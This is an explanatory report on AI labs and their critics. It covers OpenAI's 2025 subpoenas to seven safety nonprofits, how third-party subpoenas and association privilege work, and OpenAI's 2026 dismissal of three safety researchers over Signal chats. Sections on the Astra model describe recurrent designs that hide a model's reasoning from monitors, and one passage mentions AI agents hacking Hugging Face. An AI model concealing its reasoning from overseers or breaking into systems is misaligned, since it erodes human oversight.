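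Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Later that month, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This general reply to critics didn't address the dropped promise to pause or the lobbying. The signed statement does well at disclosing its signatories' jobs, but poorly on its organiser and worse on money. The charges could still be true, but these gaps gave Anthropic an easy way to change the subject, which it doesn't seem to have used.

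### Publication and later support

Before publishing an insider's claims, the group should send the lab each specific allegation and allow a few days for an answer, or less if people are in immediate danger. It should print the answer even if it is weak. The insider and their lawyer should also see every passage that depends on what the insider said, because even an unattributed quotation can reveal its source. For example, a quotation from a four-person meeting may identify the source to the other three.

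Anthropic's stock market listing creates another legal risk. Trading its shares on important unpublished information may be insider trading if an insider breached a duty by passing that information on. Staff at an advocacy group should therefore not trade a lab's shares while working on material from its employees.

An insider usually needs help for longer than the publicity lasts. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a first-person guide by someone who had faced a threat, warns that people who try to deal with problems at AI labs can end up isolated. AIWI has collected the experiences of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous insiders, including what they lost by speaking out. A group can introduce its insider to people like these, take press calls for them and help them look for work. An insider on a work visa needs an immigration lawyer before going public.

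The group should promise only what it can pay for. A lawyer who charges $600 an hour and spends ten hours a month on the case would cost $72,000 a year, even if nobody sues. That is about a seventh of the grant recommended for Encode in 2025. A group that can't afford this should tell the insider before they go public, while a support organisation still has time to take over.

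## When a lab subpoenas its critics

A group that has worked with insiders holds emails, call notes and drafts that the insiders' former lab may want to read. If the lab is in a lawsuit, it can try to get them with a third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the case. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI sent these subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits in its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

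### From Musk's lawsuit to seven nonprofits

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024 and brought the federal case that August, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion to buy it. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April, calling the offer a "fake takeover bid" and asking the court to stop what the company described as Musk's continued attacks. On 12 August Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The case now included the question of whether Musk had organised a campaign against OpenAI, which gave the company a legal reason to question other people about it.

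A week later, on the evening of 19 August, a man carrying legal documents knocked at Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma. Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was travelling, and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the group. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified six other recipients:

- Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a personal subpoena as well when a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time in August;
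- the Future of Life Institute, which received its subpoena on 2 October, after its president, Max Tegmark, had received one in August;
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which had helped to draft the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general;
- the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-maker that wanted independent control of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets;
- Ekō, a campaign group that had run a petition about the restructuring;
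- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), another opponent of the restructuring.

### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests sent to Calvin because he thought they would show the company was interested in Musk. Mowshowitz reproduced them in full in *OpenAI #15*.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Would it cover messages with former employees? |
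|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Musk's part in founding Encode, and any money from him | Only if they concerned Musk's role or money |
| 2 and 3 | Contact or coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Only if they concerned those contacts |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No, unless they had given money |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it | Yes, almost all of them |
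| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI" | Yes, if they discussed the bill |
| 8 | Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Only if they concerned his involvement |
| 9 | The February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes, if they discussed a bid |

Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with "CA legislators, college students, and former OAI employees". None of the nine requests mentions former employees, but request 6 covers "All Documents and Communications concerning the governance or organizational structure of OpenAI", and a former employee who contacted Encode in 2025 probably wrote almost entirely about those subjects.

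Johnston's subpoena left out SB 53 but included the demands about governance and funders. In October 2025 he wrote that it amounted, "practically speaking", to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes a later, less accurate description from him, that OpenAI was "asking for every former employee we had spoken to". The effect would have been much the same, because the Midas Project's files for *The OpenAI Files* included confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff, which the governance request covered.

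OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for its communications about SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' answers

Kwon said that Encode was one of the first outside organisations to file a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it strange that a safety group would side with Musk, and wanted to know whether it was working with a competitor. He gave a similar reason for the other subpoenas, writing that several organisations also campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also said the company wanted to know who funded its critics.

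Musk, a rival, was suing OpenAI and trying to buy it, so the company had good reason to ask who else was involved. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Fortune (2026) reported that court filings from August 2025 indicated he had also approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta, another rival, signed up to it.

The evidence against particular groups was much weaker. OpenAI suspected that CANI was linked to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street's former name. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and Johnston said that if Musk were funding it, "he'd have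 to be very thrifty about it". He also told Kwon that the group was 19 months old, which means it was founded in about March 2024. That was soon after Musk's first lawsuit but well before OpenAI announced the restructuring that Musk and the group both opposed.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, disputed Kwon's claim that these were routine subpoenas. He wrote that filing an amicus brief did not make Encode a party, and that Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had not filed any. Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to ask narrow, well-founded questions about Musk, but he thought these requests were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation. He had worked with several of the groups, so he was not neutral.

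Kwon answered that asking for "all" documents is standard, and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate what the recipient will produce. Much American litigation does work this way, but a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to negotiate, and requests 1 to 4 and 8 would already have answered the question about Musk. The demand for everything about SB 53 is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI sent it while legislators were still debating the bill, which included protections for whistleblowers at companies like OpenAI. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter in which the company asked California to treat labs as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. Calvin argued that this might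 have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

The technology journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering similar cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That could plausibly explain what happened in August, but Kwon defended the requests in October after reading them. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI apologised and backed down within a week of the exit agreements becoming public.

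The most notable critic was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but said OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### How a third-party subpoena works

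These steps apply in American federal courts. State courts have their own rules and deadlines.

1. A lawyer for one of the parties signs the subpoena. No judge reviews it first, so receiving one does not mean that a court has approved the demands.
2. An adult who is not a party delivers it, usually by hand. Kwon said that sheriff's deputies often do this work part-time and that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Avoiding delivery rarely works for long. In Musk's case, process servers and investigators failed 11 times to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, evidently Mira Murati, before a judge let Musk use FedEx, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*.
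3. The recipient's lawyer considers relevance and burden. The documents must bear on a claim or defence in the case, and the effort of finding them must be proportionate. Meta, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, made both arguments. It said that it had not joined Musk's bid and that OpenAI should ask the companies that had, as Fortune (2025) reported.
4. The recipient sends written objections, normally within 14 days, or sooner if the subpoena sets an earlier date. It can then withhold the documents it has objected to unless a court orders it to produce them. A recipient that misses the deadline may lose its right to object.
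5. The lawyers negotiate over dates, search terms and whose files the recipient must search.
6. If they cannot agree, the party that wants the documents can file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order their production. The recipient can file a motion to quash, which asks the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. A court near the recipient usually decides, so the Midas Project could have fought in Oklahoma.
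7. If the judge orders production, either side can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the documents and what they may use them for. The strictest kind lets only the other side's outside lawyers read them.

A dispute over documents can be quick. In xAI and X's separate lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, the plaintiffs filed a motion to compel OpenAI on 5 January 2026, and the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas issued its *Order* (2026) 17 days later. That speed helps a lab with a team of lawyers more than a nonprofit still looking for a lawyer. But ignoring a subpoena is worse than answering it badly, because a judge can hold a recipient who ignores it in contempt.

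### What the court decided and what the groups produced

No judge appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. The ruling people usually cite concerned Musk's bid. A magistrate judge had let OpenAI seek evidence about the bid, but reconsidered in August "having seen the scope" of what the company wanted. Malay Mail (2025) reported that OpenAI's lawyers insisted their requests were targeted and "span weeks, not years". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by 29 August the judge had blocked, until a later stage, further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) about the bid and any role Meta or Zuckerberg played in it.

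This weakened request 9 and the parts of requests 2 and 3 that dealt with Meta. It did not settle whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53 or Encode's donors, so Mowshowitz went too far in treating the judge's criticism as a ruling on those demands.

Encode objected and told OpenAI it would hand over no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly, and that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Both accounts can be true if the lawyers spoke before Encode sent its final objection. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote. As of late October 2025, Johnston had also avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted. The other five groups do not seem to have said what they produced.

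OpenAI was more persistent with people close to Musk than with the nonprofits. In September 2025 it complained to the judge that his associates Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall had not complied with their subpoenas, MLex (2025) reported. OpenAI does not appear to have asked any court to enforce its subpoenas against the nonprofits. Perhaps their files mattered little to its defence, or its lawyers expected a court to refuse. Either explanation makes it harder to believe that OpenAI needed everything it had asked for.

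After the jury rejected Musk's main claims in May 2026, both sides turned to a possible second phase on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). If that phase goes ahead, OpenAI could try to resume the postponed discovery.

### The First Amendment privilege for private association

A group can also object that the Constitution protects its private communications. This privilege comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which a state court had fined the civil rights organisation $100,000 for withholding its membership list. The NAACP showed that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats. The Supreme Court held that disclosure would discourage people from joining, and that the state had not given a good enough reason for it.

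In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California applied the privilege to a dispute between private parties. Opponents of Proposition 8, the state's ban on same-sex marriage, had sued to overturn it and wanted the internal messages of the campaign behind it. Under the court's test, the group resisting disclosure must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, for instance through harassment or lost members. The party demanding the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that the request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere.

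Under that test, Encode would have had a strong case against handing over its internal strategy for SB 53, because the bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit and the request had no useful limit. A demand for the names of all its donors would also have been hard to enforce. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's blanket requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. But OpenAI could probably have compelled an answer to a narrow question about money from Musk, because it was relevant to the company's counterclaims. The privilege would therefore have protected most of what the groups wanted to keep private while still letting OpenAI get the information it said it was looking for.

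In *Perry*, the privilege protected private messages about strategy among a campaign's core group, but not messages the campaign sent more widely. Later in the same case, the court ordered organisations that had campaigned against Proposition 8 to produce some of their communications, even though they were not parties. A former employee who helps a group plan its campaign may count as part of the core group, but one who sends the same account of life at OpenAI to four organisations probably does not.

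A watchdog that publishes its findings may also be able to resist a subpoena by claiming journalist's privilege. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), a nuclear company subpoenaed a filmmaker who was investigating the death of Karen Silkwood, a worker who had raised safety concerns at its plant. The federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma held that he could claim the privilege even though he was not a regular reporter. The Midas Project could have made a similar argument about its sources for *The OpenAI Files*. Judges weigh the privilege against the need for the evidence, so it doesn't guarantee protection either.

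### A former employee's messages in someone else's files

The former employee may never hear that a lab has demanded their messages. The rules require notice to the parties in the lawsuit, but not to everyone who appears in the documents. The subpoenaed group chooses which objections to raise, and it may give up some messages to protect others. A former employee who finds out in time can ask the court for a protective order in their own name, though doing so anonymously takes a lawyer and some care.

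A promise of confidentiality does not override a court order. If a judge rejects the group's objections, it must produce the documents or risk contempt. But a group that volunteers a source's name before a court orders disclosure could be sued for breaking its promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a source to seek damages from newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him. A group can honestly promise to collect as little information as possible, warn the former employee as soon as a subpoena arrives, raise every reasonable objection and produce only what a court orders.

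Suppose a former lab researcher emails an advocacy group to say that managers shortened a safety test, and attaches an internal schedule. If the group has to hand over the email, the lab learns who the source was and gets evidence for a contract claim. A protective order may stop the lab from using the email outside the existing lawsuit, but anyone who has read it will still know who sent it. Talking to their own lawyer would have been safer for the researcher, although forwarding the lawyer's advice to the group could waive attorney-client privilege.

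The lab or its opponent can also subpoena the former employee directly. In October 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Ilya Sutskever, who had long since left OpenAI, to give Musk's lawyers a document known as the "Brockman memo" and to sit for a second deposition, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). The public had known only that the memo was self-deleting, but a copy evidently survived.

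### The duty to keep records

A group does not have to keep every message for ever. It can decide in advance to delete call notes after 30 days, for example, and a support organisation can delete idle conversations, as AIWI does. If a group never collected a piece of information, or deleted it under an ordinary policy before anyone expected a lawsuit, it cannot hand that information over in response to a later subpoena.

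Once people can reasonably foresee that they will be a party to a lawsuit, they must keep anything relevant to it. This applies to a dismissed researcher who is thinking of suing as well as to the lab. Someone who is not a party generally has no such duty until a subpoena arrives, but the safer course is to start earlier if a demand looks likely, for instance after a lab's lawyer writes to the group. The group should then:

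- turn off automatic deletion and disappearing messages, including on staff members' own phones;
- tell everyone who may hold relevant records, including volunteers and former staff, to keep them;
- write down what it has kept and when it began;
- leave decisions about what is relevant to its lawyer.

Deleting messages to protect a source can be much worse for everyone than producing them. If a party deliberately destroys evidence, a judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Federal law also makes it a crime to corruptly destroy a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. A group has to protect its sources through its objections to the subpoena and, before any dispute arises, by keeping fewer records.

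### Whether the subpoenas silenced anyone

The clearest harm was financial. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying with such broad requests and fighting them would both be expensive. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For the Midas Project, a $30,000 legal bill would have taken at least 40% of its income from the previous year.

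Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. This is only one organisation's account, and news coverage of the dispute may have worried insurers as much as the subpoena did. But if other small groups have the same experience, a lab could make its critics much more vulnerable to a later lawsuit without winning anything in court.

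The groups kept speaking publicly. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before describing the subpoena in full, but he said this was to keep attention on the bill. His posts drew far more attention to OpenAI's conduct than the groups had managed before. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that includes the San Francisco Foundation, was planning further campaigns in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). One member, PICO California, had accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and still intended to stay in the coalition. In February 2026 a watchdog group, apparently the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

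The effect on current and former lab staff is harder to see. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that people who had spoken to Encode, probably including OpenAI employees, would not want OpenAI to read their messages. Someone who decided in October 2025 not to contact an advocacy group would have left no record, and nobody seems to have surveyed potential sources. Support organisations such as AIWI and Psst could help by publishing monthly counts of the people who contacted them before and after the subpoenas became public. It is reasonable to believe that the subpoenas discouraged some sources, but without such figures nobody can say how many.

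### Similar action by other AI companies

No other frontier lab appears to have subpoenaed a group of AI safety critics in this way. The closest comparison is with Musk's company X, which sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case the next year. X also sued Media Matters, which had reported that advertisements were appearing beside extremist posts, and demanded information about its donors. In October 2024, a federal appeals court paused an order requiring Media Matters to hand over that information, partly because of the risk to the donors' First Amendment rights. X was still a separate social media company when it brought these cases, since Musk's AI lab, xAI, did not acquire it until March 2025. X's actions were also harsher than OpenAI's toward the seven nonprofits, because X sued its critics directly.

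## When a lab investigates its staff's outside contacts

A lab can call its employees into a meeting and ask what they have told outsiders, without needing a subpoena. OpenAI's security staff did this in September 2026, and on 1 October the company dismissed three of the people they had questioned: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The three say they were doing their jobs and that the company punished them for pressing it on safety. Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

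### The researchers' work and their contact with Ryan Greenblatt

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, staff at several labs were discussing new model designs that would let an AI system reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

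By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the logs. Korbak, who dealt with Greenblatt over the break-in, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that the outside investigators had two days on site at first and six in total. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get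 enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Greenblatt was therefore both an investigator whom METR had brought in with OpenAI's consent and a campaigner for limits on how labs design their models. Korbak's job probably included messaging him about the Hugging Face logs, but probably not about an unreleased design, unless someone at OpenAI had approved the message.

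### The report on Astra and the search for a leak

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps as readable text. A recurrent model can run its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so more of its reasoning happens where people can't read it.

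Pachocki called the report "confused". Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that he also acknowledged early that month that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight. The techniques' names were therefore in public use within eight days of the article.

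Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. They found that some researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a Signal setting that erases messages after a chosen time.

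About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving The Information anything confidential and says he never shares such information with reporters. OpenAI's apparent theory is that someone at the company told Greenblatt about the design and that he then told a reporter. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an employee could have told him too much without his passing it on, and The Information could have had another source.

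In the table, "agreed" includes facts that news reports state and neither side has publicly disputed.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR | Agreed |
| Korbak used Signal as well as Slack to talk to Greenblatt | Agreed; OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel |
| Some of the three had disappearing messages on in chats with Greenblatt | Agreed |
| Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | Alleged by Balesni; no public answer from OpenAI |
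| The three gave confidential information to an outsider | Alleged by OpenAI, without details; denied by all three |
| Greenblatt was The Information's source | Suspected by investigators, according to Balesni; denied by Greenblatt |
| The three broke information policies more than once | Alleged by OpenAI; denied by all three |
| OpenAI gave no written account of what they had mishandled | Alleged by all three; no public answer from OpenAI |
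| OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns | Alleged by all three; denied by OpenAI |

### Whether a company may look at a personal phone

California restricts these searches. Section 980 of its Labor Code generally bars employers from asking employees to disclose their personal social media or open it in the employer's presence. The definition of social media includes text and instant messages. Employers may still request material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation, but they may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

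Chats with a suspected leaker probably fall within that exception, but the phone's other contents probably don't. The public accounts don't show how much OpenAI's investigators looked at, or whether they told the three that they could refuse. An employee can ask which conversations the company wants and why, and request time to call a lawyer. The company can't legally dismiss someone for refusing an unlawful request, but an employee who refuses a lawful one has little protection.

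OpenAI objects to Apple's handling of personal devices. Apple sued it in July over alleged theft of trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, OpenAI replied that the case relied on unauthorised monitoring of a former Apple employee's personal messages. The situations differ because that employee had already left Apple, while OpenAI's researchers were current staff whom the company asked directly. Still, the researchers' lawyer would probably quote OpenAI's own filing on how intrusive such searches can be.

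### The reason OpenAI gave each person

Korbak has described his dismissal in slightly different ways. On 8 October he posted that OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and had given no details or other reason. He later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had cited a breach of trust, saying he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders had cited disappearing messages. These accounts are compatible if the company meant his Signal chats with Greenblatt, who was working for METR, but OpenAI's lawyers would ask him about the differences.

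Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing.

Wang says OpenAI gave her an unrelated reason for her dismissal, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it never did. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* adds that her phone showed the executive's inbox mixed in with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, told the executive immediately.

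An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what it did object to. The company may have believed that Wang read more than she admits or used something she read, but it has not said so publicly.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information and said their outside contacts were within the scope of their jobs and took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models, let its researchers keep talking to the wider safety field, set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, and keep its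 promise to bring in outside safety auditors.

OpenAI accepted the recommendations almost at once. On 7 October, before the letter became public, a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with them. But OpenAI did not accept the researchers' account of their dismissal. In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

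OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ. If so, the public argument about METR and Signal may concern only part of the case. But the charge is too general for anyone to test or for the researchers to answer. The statement also doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had told the researchers what the other violations were.

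### OpenAI's case

A lab's design ideas are valuable and easy to leak. An employee can explain a new architecture in one conversation, while stealing a model's weights requires moving enormous files. A competitor who learns the architecture may save months of failed experiments. Anthropic seems to agree, since it told employees not to share model architectures when it gave METR staff broad access to its systems in October, because of the high risk of a leak.

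OpenAI also had reason to fear spies. On 30 September, the day before the dismissals, it found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*. Nothing links the engineer to the three researchers. OpenAI had examined their phones about a week before it found the device, so the discovery can't have prompted that search, but it may have made executives less willing to overlook doubts about someone they had to trust with secrets.

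The choice of Signal matters even if every message was innocent, because disappearing messages remove the record that would show whether a conversation stayed within its limits. OpenAI was also answering questions from Congress about Hugging Face, where Representative Casar had first written to the company on 10 August, so it had good reason to want work messages kept where its lawyers could find them. Permission to discuss a proposal also doesn't cover the secret research behind it. A researcher who removes the details they consider sensitive may still leave in something that a rival's engineers would recognise.

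OpenAI may also have legitimate reasons for its silence. If an employee did reveal a design secret, describing the offence would confirm the secret to OpenAI's competitors. A detailed accusation could also lead to a defamation suit, and publishing the evidence might expose other people's private emails.

OpenAI has tolerated public criticism from employees, including these three. Korbak kept his job after posting that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. Joshua Achiam, who criticised its subpoenas to nonprofits, still worked there months later, under a new title. OpenAI says it championed the three researchers' voices, and its record gives that claim some support.

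### The researchers' case

OpenAI had set up or approved the contacts it later objected to. It made Korbak the link to METR, accepted an investigation in which Greenblatt took part, and, according to Balesni, authorised Balesni to discuss monitoring with Greenblatt. Financial Express reports that the letter says Balesni kept his managers informed throughout. The letter also says OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. A researcher who kept to the working practices of August could have broken a rule that OpenAI adopted or began to enforce only in September.

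Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone, a reasonable precaution for a person discussing how AI agents hacked a company. OpenAI says using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals but has not named the others.

The three had been among the company's most persistent internal critics. Besides circulating his proposal, Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had been one of the more outspoken people at OpenAI about how hard it was to monitor Astra, according to Mowshowitz. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety can catch up. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above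 its short-term corporate interests.

Balesni and Korbak's advocacy fits both sides' accounts, though. The leak concerned the kind of design they had argued against, so investigators had an obvious reason to suspect them. An executive tired of their objections would also have had a motive to use the leak against them.

Balesni said part of him wished the explanation for the dismissals was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case, the dismissals would be unfair to the researchers but not a punishment for speaking about safety. This explanation is at least as plausible as deliberate retaliation, given how many security failures OpenAI was handling at once.

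### Developments up to December 2026

The 20 House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what each researcher had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers were in the minority and had no power to subpoena one.

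On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, although OpenAI acknowledged that the new assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

At about the same time, California sued OpenAI over the behaviour of its AI agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state could demand internal messages about how OpenAI treated safety staff, so its case may reveal evidence about the dismissals before any lawsuit by the researchers does. None of the three appears to have sued.

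### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals also followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account, but Aschenbrenner gave a long one to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

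Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He said this was normal practice at the time. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and sent it to board members after a security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for that, and later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again.

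He had other disagreements with the leadership. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman in 2023. About 95% of employees signed it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

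Like the 2026 case, Aschenbrenner's involved an internal search for a leak and a document, shared with outside safety researchers, that its author says he had cleaned of sensitive material. But Aschenbrenner could name the document and the sentence OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could judge whether the reason was serious. Mowshowitz thought this openness had made OpenAI look worse and might explain why it said less in 2026.

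In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and had doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Her case did not involve a leak or an outside group, and the evidence would be mainly testimony from people who saw how she treated the colleague.

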